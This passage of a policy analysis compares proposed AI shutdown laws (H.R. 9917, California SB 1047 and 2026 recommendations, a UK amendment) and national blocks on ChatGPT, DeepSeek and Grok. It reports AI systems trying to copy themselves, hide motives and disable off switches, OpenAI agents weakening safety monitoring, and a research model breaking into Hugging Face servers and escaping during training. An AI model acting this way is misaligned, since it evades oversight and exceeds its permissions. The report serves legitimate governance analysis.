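The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down an AI system. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's agency for defending computer networks.

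The June order against Anthropic is a likelier inspiration for the bill than the break-in at Hugging Face. News reports linked the bill to the break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, but the sponsors' text has a drafting date of 13 July, before either company had made the attack public. The sponsors' press release also mentioned the June order, according to James in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The early drafting date helps explain why the bill fits the break-in so poorly.

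### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The Secretary would work out the price.

For the rules to apply, a company must operate a covered system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer the system to others through an API, a hosted service or similar means. The company and its affiliates must also have taken in a combined total of at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

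The revenue condition may have a loophole because the revenue must come from "such technology". If that means one particular model, the developer of a model released this year might escape the law until January, since the model earned nothing last year. The sponsors presumably meant all of a company's covered systems taken together, but the text is unclear.

The bill can also cover a company that did not train the model. A large software firm that builds its main product on another company's model could meet all three conditions. It could shut down its own product on the Secretary's order, but the model would keep running for the developer's other customers. The Secretary would need to issue a second order to the developer to stop the model for those customers.

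The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days after the law is enacted and every year after that. Each time, the Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the national security risks and how developers make their weights available. Regular updates are a sensible precaution in a field where prices change quickly, but they would let the Secretary extend the law to new companies without another vote in Congress.

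### What a company must be able to do

CISA would have 90 days to write rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to stop inference on a covered system, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

The list omits training, although a model can also act on the world while it is being trained. The bill does not define "shut down", so CISA might interpret it to include stopping training, but a company could dispute that.

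The power to suspend accounts is broad. The bill would require every large AI company to be able to suspend any user whom the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a serious incident, a breach of the law or a breach of the system's terms of service. It does not clearly oblige the company to suspend a user merely because the Secretary has named them.

CISA must also consider requiring graduated measures that would apply when there is credible evidence that a serious incident may happen, but the final rules could leave them out. The bill suggests slowing inference, reducing computing power, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. CISA must weigh the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

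The mandatory rules are due after 90 days, but CISA has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to shut a system down. Companies could therefore have to comply with the rules before CISA publishes the standards.

The bill largely leaves CISA to decide whether a covered company that both serves a model and publishes its weights must be able to stop inference on every copy or only on its own. The company cannot stop copies that others have downloaded and run, so the first requirement would amount to a ban on publishing the weights. The second would allow publication, but a government order would not stop the downloaded copies.

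### What counts as an incident

The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system.
- The system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
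- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions, subverts monitoring or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. This is broader than the term's usual meaning because it covers systems that the operator can still easily stop.

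Only the second kind of incident requires any harm, so the requirement that an incident "has occurred" can be met before anyone gets hurt. For example, an official would not need to wait for ten deaths if a model had already disabled its monitoring.

These earlier signs are also realistic. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable their off switches. The two cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened its safety monitoring would probably qualify if they happened outside a test. The bill does not require an unintended goal to be dangerous, so even a trivial one can count. The main protection against overreaction is a separate rule that the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

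The bill would give the Secretary no power to act on a model's dangerous capabilities alone. If tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, but it had hidden nothing and disobeyed nobody, there would be no covered incident. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a broader power than the bill's text provides, covering any system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

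The June order against Anthropic would probably have failed the same test. Researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards, but the model had not sabotaged a shutdown or deceived a monitor, and nobody had reported deaths or damage on the required scale. The government could argue that a jailbroken model is pursuing an unintended goal, but it is more natural to say that the user is pursuing one. The bill would also leave the export control law in place, so the government could still use that law when the new one did not apply.

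### From the order to the courtroom

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Neither can veto the order. The order can require any of the four actions that companies must be able to carry out, or another proportionate step.

The company must then do three more things "as soon as practicable". It must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the technical records of what the system did). It must tell operators and users, as far as it can, about the order and how the order may affect them. It must also confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.

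Preserving the weights helps investigators reconstruct what happened and lets the company restart the model if the order proves mistaken. It also leaves a dangerous model in storage, where a thief or a compromised administrator could access it. The bill does not require the company to isolate the preserved copy.

CISA must check that the company has obeyed, using an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This is one of the bill's best features, because the government would not have to rely on the company's own confirmation.

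If the Secretary issues an order at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must keep obeying the order while it waits for a decision. If it files at the last moment, the Secretary has until the following Monday to decide. The petition fails if the Secretary does not respond by then, so the official who issued the order can defeat the appeal by doing nothing. Under India's telecom rules, by contrast, an emergency order lapses unless a senior official acts.

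The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer first. Under the bill, a petition to the Secretary does not suspend the order. The bill does not mention a stay by the court, but federal appeals courts can normally suspend an agency's order during review, so a company with a strong case would probably ask for a stay on the first day.

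The bill gives only the company a right of review. A hospital that depends on the model could lose access, and the bill would give it no way to contest the order. The hospital would have to persuade the company to sue or find a basis for suing in another law. By contrast, California's law on phone shutdowns lets anyone who loses service ask a court to restore it.

The bill also sets no end date for an order and no procedure for lifting one. It requires the Secretary to report to Congress on the incident and the actions ordered, but sets no deadline. It does not require the Secretary to publish the order. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from federal and state freedom of information laws, which may encourage them to be frank but would make it harder for outsiders to judge the evidence.

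A company could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with $500 million a year in covered revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum emergency penalty would be nearly 15 times its daily covered revenue. A much larger company might find the fine easier to bear.

In either case, the Secretary must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so the fine would come too late to force an immediate shutdown. To force one, the Attorney General could ask a federal court for relief, including when a violation is about to occur. Small violations and technical defects do not count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery, which is reasonable for a paperwork error but should not excuse a switch that failed in an emergency.

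### Would it have reached the break-in at Hugging Face?

OpenAI would probably have counted as a covered company because of its commercial products. It is much less certain that the law would have applied to the research model that did most of the hacking.

The definition of a covered system depends only on its development cost, which suggests that an unreleased model would be covered if it cost enough. The rules would also apply to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could cover everything a covered company runs. But the conditions for being a covered company refer repeatedly to "such technology", which the company must sell to others. OpenAI could therefore argue that the law applies only to the systems it sells, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets the bill that way.

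The exclusion for testing is a greater obstacle. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the incident happened "during an internal evaluation". On the simplest reading, the proposed law would not cover the break-in.

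That reading is open to reasonable dispute. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions. Hugging Face's production servers were not a simulation, and OpenAI did not control them. A judge might therefore decide that the test legally ended when the agents left the sandbox. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and the agents were still working on the test questions when they broke into the servers. The outcome would depend on whether "outside" refers to the purpose of the run or the place where the agents acted.

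The sponsors had good reason to include some exclusion for testing. Testers try to get models to deceive their monitors or resist a shutdown. If every successful attempt counted as an incident, companies would have to report safety research to the government, and some might do less of it. A narrower exclusion could protect tests whose effects stay inside the test environment, while anything that affects an outside system would still count as an incident. The Secretary could not make this change by rule, because the annual updates can change which companies and systems are covered but not the definition of an incident.

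The exclusion might not apply to the September escape, because OpenAI's agent reached the internet during a training run, and training is not obviously structured testing. OpenAI could still argue that the law did not cover an unreleased model. The bill would work best for an agent on general sale that misbehaved in a customer's service.

Even if the July break-in had counted, the shutdown order might have come too late. Under the bill, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report the break-in, 15 days after its responders made the connection. By then the company had stopped every version of the research model it could find.

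In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, T.J. Marlin, chief executive of the security company Guardrail Technologies, supports the idea of the bill but calls detection "the real bottleneck". He also warns that an attacker might steal the switch, hold it for ransom or send a forged order. The bill contains no procedure for confirming that an order is genuine, although American officials use one for phone shutdowns.

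The bill's supporters make a strong case for its more modest half, the duty to maintain working controls. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Washington advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Computer Weekly that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, so this is a real concern. The duty would be useful even if the Secretary never issued an order, particularly if CISA also required companies to test the controls.

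### What happened in Congress

Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill in 2026, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control the House, and Lieu's new post should make it easier to get the bill heard.

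Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to install an emergency switch, according to Mark's *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (2026). In September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but the Senate blocked the request, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection is enough to defeat such a request, so the result shows only that at least one senator objected, not that a majority opposed the bill.

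Other drafts would let the government act earlier. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Blocking a release avoids much of the disruption of a shutdown because nobody depends on the model yet. But it requires officials to predict the danger from tests, and it doesn't protect against a model that escapes before its developer decides to release it.

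On 19 November, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and give the government targeted emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Unlike under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would not have to wait for a covered incident. But Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warns that phrases like this leave officials to use their judgment, without a measurable threshold. That could let them act in time to prevent a disaster, but also on weak evidence. Much would depend on how the full text defined the danger and how soon a court could review the decision.

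Congress could also limit what the states do. As introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This could prevent California from requiring independent checks of a company's kill switch, even if the state kept the power to order a shutdown. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. In November, Trahan outlined a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws offering more protection than the federal one. Lieu has said he would reject federal rules that prevent states from requiring more.

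### California's two attempts

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model (California Legislature, *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*). The bill, which did not become law, covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million, with a lower threshold for models that companies had adapted from them.

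SB 1047 was more precise than the federal bill on two points that caused problems in 2026. Its definition of a full shutdown included training as well as operation, so the duty would have applied to a large enough internal research model. The definition also covered only copies and derivatives the developer controlled, so a company that published its weights would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers.

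The bill also covered cases where a developer did not own the machines. Companies operating large computing clusters would have had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. This would have helped with the agent that had rented servers under a firm's name, if someone had identified the right customer.

SB 1047 would not have given any official the power to order an emergency shutdown. The developer would have written its own safety protocol, including the conditions for shutting a model down. The state attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law and asked a court for an injunction. For violations that caused death, serious damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

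Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His objection was broader than the shutdown duty. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report called for rules in proportion to the risk, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

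Their work led to SB 53, signed by Newsom in 2025 and in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), timely reports let the government monitor, assess and respond to new risks. But the law does not require a kill switch or give the state power to order a shutdown, so in an emergency California might learn of the danger and have to ask the company to stop. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

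After the summer's incidents, Newsom returned to the idea and signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026. The order directed the state's Government Operations Agency to study whether changes to the law would be feasible and effective, and to make recommendations by 16 November. The possible changes included requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent verification organisation continually checking that it works, and placing such organisations inside developers' laboratories. The order imposed no new duties on AI companies.

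The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that companies develop verified risk-containment protocols for shutting down their models, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026). The state would have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input.

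A containment protocol is a better basis for an emergency order than a switch alone, because it can specify which accounts to suspend, which connections to cut and what to do with other copies. The recommendations also cover more of a model's life than H.R. 9917, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Outsiders could therefore check how to stop a model before it went on sale. The executive order had specifically called for recommendations on how to include the recent loss-of-control incidents at large developers in the state's reporting rules.

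The proposal leaves open the most contested decision, which is who could order a shutdown and on what grounds. The governor's announcement gives the power to "the state" without naming an official. The Office of Emergency Services helped with the report, but helping to write a recommendation does not give it the authority to turn off a product used around the world. "Emergency" is also a broad trigger unless the legislature defines it. If an order takes effect immediately, a company could dispute a vague definition only after its customers had lost the service.

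California has until 1 May 2027 to publish the procedures and criteria for independent verification organisations to apply. If the legislature required companies to have verified shutdown controls before then, no licensed organisation would be available to verify them. Government inspectors could do this temporarily, if the state could recruit people with the necessary skills.

The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Bureau of AI reports that California's governor-elect intends to work with the legislature on them from January. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced bills on recursive self-improvement and independent oversight of frontier developers on the first day of the new legislative session in December. According to the same article, a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years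 state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The act could block at least part of California's plan before the state uses it.

### Britain's last-resort powers

The British proposal covers the buildings that house AI models as well as the models themselves. In May 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, backed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other members from several parties sponsored it. The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

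The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow ministers to make regulations that let the Secretary of State, a government minister, order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system it runs. Passing the amendment would not itself create this power, because ministers would still have to make the regulations.

The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of an important network's security or operation, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Such a risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life. The minister could act before the harm happened, for example if AI agents had taken over part of an electricity company's network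 but had not yet caused a blackout.

Unlike the American bill, the amendment expressly covers both autonomous and non-autonomous causes, so it could apply if criminals used a model to attack a hospital network. Its definition of an AI system is broad and sets no minimum cost or revenue, so the amendment could also cover a cheap model that caused a serious emergency.

But the amendment has much the same gap for unreleased models. It requires the AI system to be available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. A research model used only by its developer would not meet that condition, even if it hacked a power company. The sponsors could close this gap by defining the emergency by the system's effects, regardless of who normally has access to it.

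The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving a direction, explain the reasons and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but sets no such deadline. A public explanation could embarrass a minister who acted on weak evidence, but by then the shutdown would have done most of its damage.

Sobel's amendment emphasises preparation more than the American proposal does. Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, maintain secure communication channels with the minister and take part in regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and fix its causes before reopening. Exercises can help a company discover problems before a real attack, such as an out-of-date contact number or backup generators that keep the machines running.

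The orders would go to data-centre operators, who often cannot tell which customer's model is causing the problem, so the minister might have to close a whole building. An order to a British operator would also not stop a copy of the model running abroad, even if that copy was attacking British networks.

Breaking the preparation rules would be an offence. The amendment does not make it an offence to disobey the shutdown direction itself, so ministers would have to create that offence in the regulations if they wanted one. If the minister believed that someone was breaking the preparation rules or was about to, officials could close premises, turn off systems or take other necessary steps. They would have to give written reasons as soon as reasonably practicable and tell the operator of its right to go to the High Court.

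Under the British proposal, the High Court could confirm, change or cancel the enforcement requirements and order compensation. The right to apply to the court does not explicitly cover the minister's original direction, which an operator would normally challenge through judicial review. H.R. 9917 does not provide compensation for a company that closes a system because of a mistaken order.

ControlAI says the amendment could be the first law to define superintelligence. The relevant wording describes systems that escape human oversight and threaten national security and international stability. It appears only in a duty to report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, and does not determine when the minister can use the shutdown power. As of 3 June 2026, the House of Commons had not considered the amendment.

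The table compares the four proposals with the clearest shutdown provisions. It includes SB 1047 because that bill addressed training and copies outside a developer's control more precisely than the later American bill.

| Proposal | Who orders | Trigger | Measures | When effective | Review | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consultation | A covered incident has occurred outside structured testing | Stop inference, end access, suspend accounts, shut down, or another proportionate step | On the order; a petition to the Secretary does not suspend it | Secretary within five days of a petition; federal appeals court | Up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions | Proposed; in House committee in late November 2026 |
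| California SB 1047 | No official; the developer follows its own protocol, or a court grants an injunction | Conditions in the developer's protocol, or a legal violation | Stop training and all copies the developer controls | Promptly once the developer decides | Court, if the attorney general sues | Up to 10% of training compute cost; 30% for later violations | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's 2026 recommendations | The state; the governor's announcement names no official | An emergency | Shutdown, supported by a verified containment protocol | Immediately | For legislation to settle | For legislation to settle | Recommended in November 2026 |
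| Sobel's amendment, NC12 | Secretary of State, under future regulations | Reasonable grounds to believe an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | Shut down a data centre or an AI system it runs | For regulations to settle | Judicial review of a direction; High Court for enforcement steps | Offence for breaking the preparation rules | Proposed; not considered by the Commons as of 3 June 2026 |

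## Can an AI system be confined to one country or kept out of it?

A government can keep most of its residents off a hosted AI service if the company running it cooperates. It has much less control over a company that refuses, and very little over copies of the weights that other people hold. The best evidence comes from national blocks on three chatbots between 2023 and 2026. Those blocks were about privacy and sexual images, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that is trying to cross a border.

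### Users, machines and owners

A geographic restriction can depend on where the users are, where the model runs or who owns the customer. Suppose a Chinese company's office in Singapore uses an American model that runs in a data centre in Ireland. A ban on users in China would not affect the office, because its staff are in Singapore. A rule that the model must run in the United States would stop the Irish data centre from serving it to anyone. A ban on Chinese-owned customers would block the office, even though its staff and the data centre are outside China.

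Companies usually enforce rules about users' location by checking internet addresses. Each request includes the address the answer should be sent to, and commercial databases list the country where each address is probably in use. The check takes a fraction of a second and can cover a whole country at once. But it can get a user's country wrong. A virtual private network (VPN) relays a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the service receives that server's address instead of the user's.

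Payment and identity checks are slower but harder to evade. A bank card is issued in a known country and a passport shows its holder's nationality, though neither proves where the person is today. Free services have no payment to check, and a company that demanded a passport from every user would lose some lawful users and have to protect a large store of sensitive data. If the customer is a company that uses the AI system in its own product, the developer has to rely on that company to check who the product's users are.

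When the company running a service will not cooperate, a government can turn to the businesses between the service and its users. Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores in one country. That stops new downloads, but installed copies and the website keep working. Internet providers can refuse to look up the service's domain name or to carry traffic to its IP addresses, which affects both the app and the website. This may also cut off unrelated sites that share an address, and it does not stop other companies' products that use the same model under their own names.

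A rule about where a model runs is easier to check, at least at first, because cloud companies let customers choose the country and inspectors can visit the data centre. The rule fails once someone copies the weights, and by itself it doesn't stop people abroad from sending requests to the permitted data centre.

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see other people's conversation titles. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets an authority limit or ban the use of personal data. The president acted alone under an urgency procedure. As Il Foglio (2023) explained, the order would lapse unless the full four-member board confirmed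 it within a month, and the board did so on 8 April.

The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI itself then blocked users in Italy, so the Garante did not need internet providers' help.

OpenAI and the Garante met by videoconference on 5 April, and six days later the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine requirements. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet seven of them, and the ban would stop applying once it did. It had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people in Italy object to that use, and let them correct or erase false statements about themselves. It also had to change its legal grounds for training on users' data and ask users their age. The other two requirements, a plan for age verification and a public information campaign, had later deadlines. ChatGPT returned about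 four weeks after the ban began. OpenAI knew what it had to do to return to the market, whereas Anthropic did not when it received its unexplained order in June 2026.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the ban to measure how losing access to a model affected programmers' output. They compared programmers in Italy with others in Austria and France, using GitHub records for more than 8,000 people. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. The 50% figure refers only to the chance that a programmer published a software release on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The drop appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

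In a follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same economists compared the four days before the ban with the four days after and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues thought this window was too short because software projects take weeks. In *Beyond Code* (2025), they studied 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over four months and found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%. Their estimate is more useful for a shutdown that lasts weeks, but it comes from early 2023, when far fewer people had built their work around AI.

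These studies also give some idea of how well the block worked. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians turned to tools for bypassing internet restrictions, judging by Google searches about VPNs and the use of Tor, software that conceals where a connection comes from. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether VPNs or rival models could have distorted their results and concluded that the effect was small. If both are right, some people got around the block, but it still cut off enough developers to have a measurable effect on their work.

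The Garante took much longer to fine OpenAI for its original conduct. It imposed a €15 million penalty in November 2024, which a Rome court annulled on 18 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Under the GDPR, a company with its main European establishment in one member state normally answers to that state's authority. OpenAI had no such establishment when the Garante banned ChatGPT, but Ireland's regulator recognised its Irish subsidiary as one in February 2024, before the fine. The court decided that the case had therefore passed to Ireland. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken privacy law.

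The same rule would now constrain a national regulator that wanted to repeat the 2023 ban. In an emergency, however, Article 66 of the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months.

### Italy and DeepSeek

The Garante's next major block was against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, after a complaint from the consumer group Altroconsumo, the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek had 20 days to reply and did so within one day. It said that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR.

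The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected this because people in Italy could still use the website. The full board ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately, under the same article it had used against OpenAI. It found, among other breaches, that DeepSeek stored the data in China without the required safeguards and had not appointed a representative in the EU. DeepSeek had 60 days to appeal to an Italian court.

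The order imposes a "definitive" limitation with no end date. D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, reads it as lasting until DeepSeek has dealt with the problems the investigation finds. Global Trade Alert's *Italy* (2025) lists the measure as in force, with no revocation date.

The restriction was only partly effective. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who had already downloaded the app could still use it and that the website still worked. The Garante had written to an association of internet providers to point out the offence, but Italian law gave it no power to make them block a service over privacy, although they must block illegal betting sites and pirated football. The association was willing to talk, but its members blocked services only when legally required to. The Garante considered asking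 the communications regulator for help or parliament for a new law.

DeepSeek cooperated more with an Italian authority that asked for less. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that it agreed with the competition authority, AGCM, to launch its first country-specific chatbot, for Italy. DeepSeek had earlier told another Italian regulator that it was not in the Italian market. AGCM had accused it of not warning users clearly enough that the chatbot can produce false information. By the end of April, DeepSeek had put permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window, according to AGCM (2026). The competition case was separate from the privacy order and did not lift it.

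### Grok in Southeast Asia

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). People were using it to make sexual images of real women and children.

Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January, then summoned X, the social network through which most people use Grok, to explain itself. According to RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* (2026), the ministry relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation whose Article 9 requires online services to make sure they do not contain or spread prohibited content.

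Malaysia's communications regulator, MCMC, wrote to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January to demand technical safeguards against content that could break section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. Bernama reported that MCMC judged the replies insufficient because they relied mainly on users to report bad images. The communications minister said he then ordered the restriction himself, and that it applied to Grok but not to the rest of X. It began on 11 January. The Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January, according to RSIS (2026).

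The blocks were short. MCMC met X on 21 January and had lifted its restriction by 23 January (Wong, 2026, *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*). The Philippines restored access at about the same time. Indonesia's ministry began restoring access conditionally after X sent a letter promising stronger safeguards, limits on some features and an incident-handling procedure. According to ANTARA, officials would keep checking and could reimpose the ban. The ministry's statement dates from 1 February, but ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) had reported a week earlier that access was back, so Indonesia's block lasted either two or three weeks.

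X's promises mattered more here than OpenAI's had in Italy. MCMC's statement, quoted in The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*, refers to X's "clarifications and initial confirmations" and to continued monitoring, but mentions no test by the regulator. MCMC could fairly easily have tried the banned requests on the image generator and published the results.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people the blocks kept from using Grok. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reported that Grok remained available in both countries and that Indonesia's block may have covered only the app and not the website. It is also hard to credit the blocks alone with changing X's behaviour, because they were only part of the pressure X faced from several governments at once. Britain did not block Grok, but Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of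 X on 12 January, and three days later it noted that X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people.

### Restrictions that companies set

AI companies also set their own geographic restrictions. Anthropic has long refused to serve users in China, but Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, published in September 2025, Anthropic closed its services to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country it does not serve. The rule applies wherever the organisation operates, so it would exclude a Chinese company's office in Singapore.

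This is a term of service, and Anthropic can change it. To enforce it, a developer has to identify the customer's shareholders from company registers, bank details and the customer's own declarations. That is practical for a large business customer with public accounts, but much harder when ownership runs through several countries with closed registers. A shareholder can also control a company with less than half of its shares. The developer may not notice an employee who opens a personal account.

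A company can also keep a model out of a country by not releasing it there. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith, who argues against a new British power to inspect foreign developers, blames regulation. Whatever the cause, a government that depends on foreign models has to consider that a developer may respond to a strict rule by leaving.

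### China's draft export controls

A country can use export controls to restrict where a model runs before any other country decides whether to admit it. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

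Under the draft, a Chinese developer could run a model on servers in China for users in Jakarta, but might need a licence to install the same model in a data centre in Singapore. The weights would stay in China, where the authorities could order the developer to switch the model off for everyone. The American order of June 2026 instead restricted who could use the models, not where they ran.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not restrict Chinese models that people have already downloaded. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. The controls are only proposed, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

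### Checking where chips are

The United States has concentrated on chips, which are harder to copy than weights. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had nonetheless brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The range is wide because investigators know only about the smuggling they catch. The US government has also relaxed the limits by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, which Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect to help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term.

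The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require companies to verify where exported AI chips are. In mid-November 2026, senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Jacob Feldgoise and other researchers at CSET compared five categories of location check for AI chips: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation can use satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or signals called pings. An acceptable method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four criteria, and the other methods fell short on security, Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

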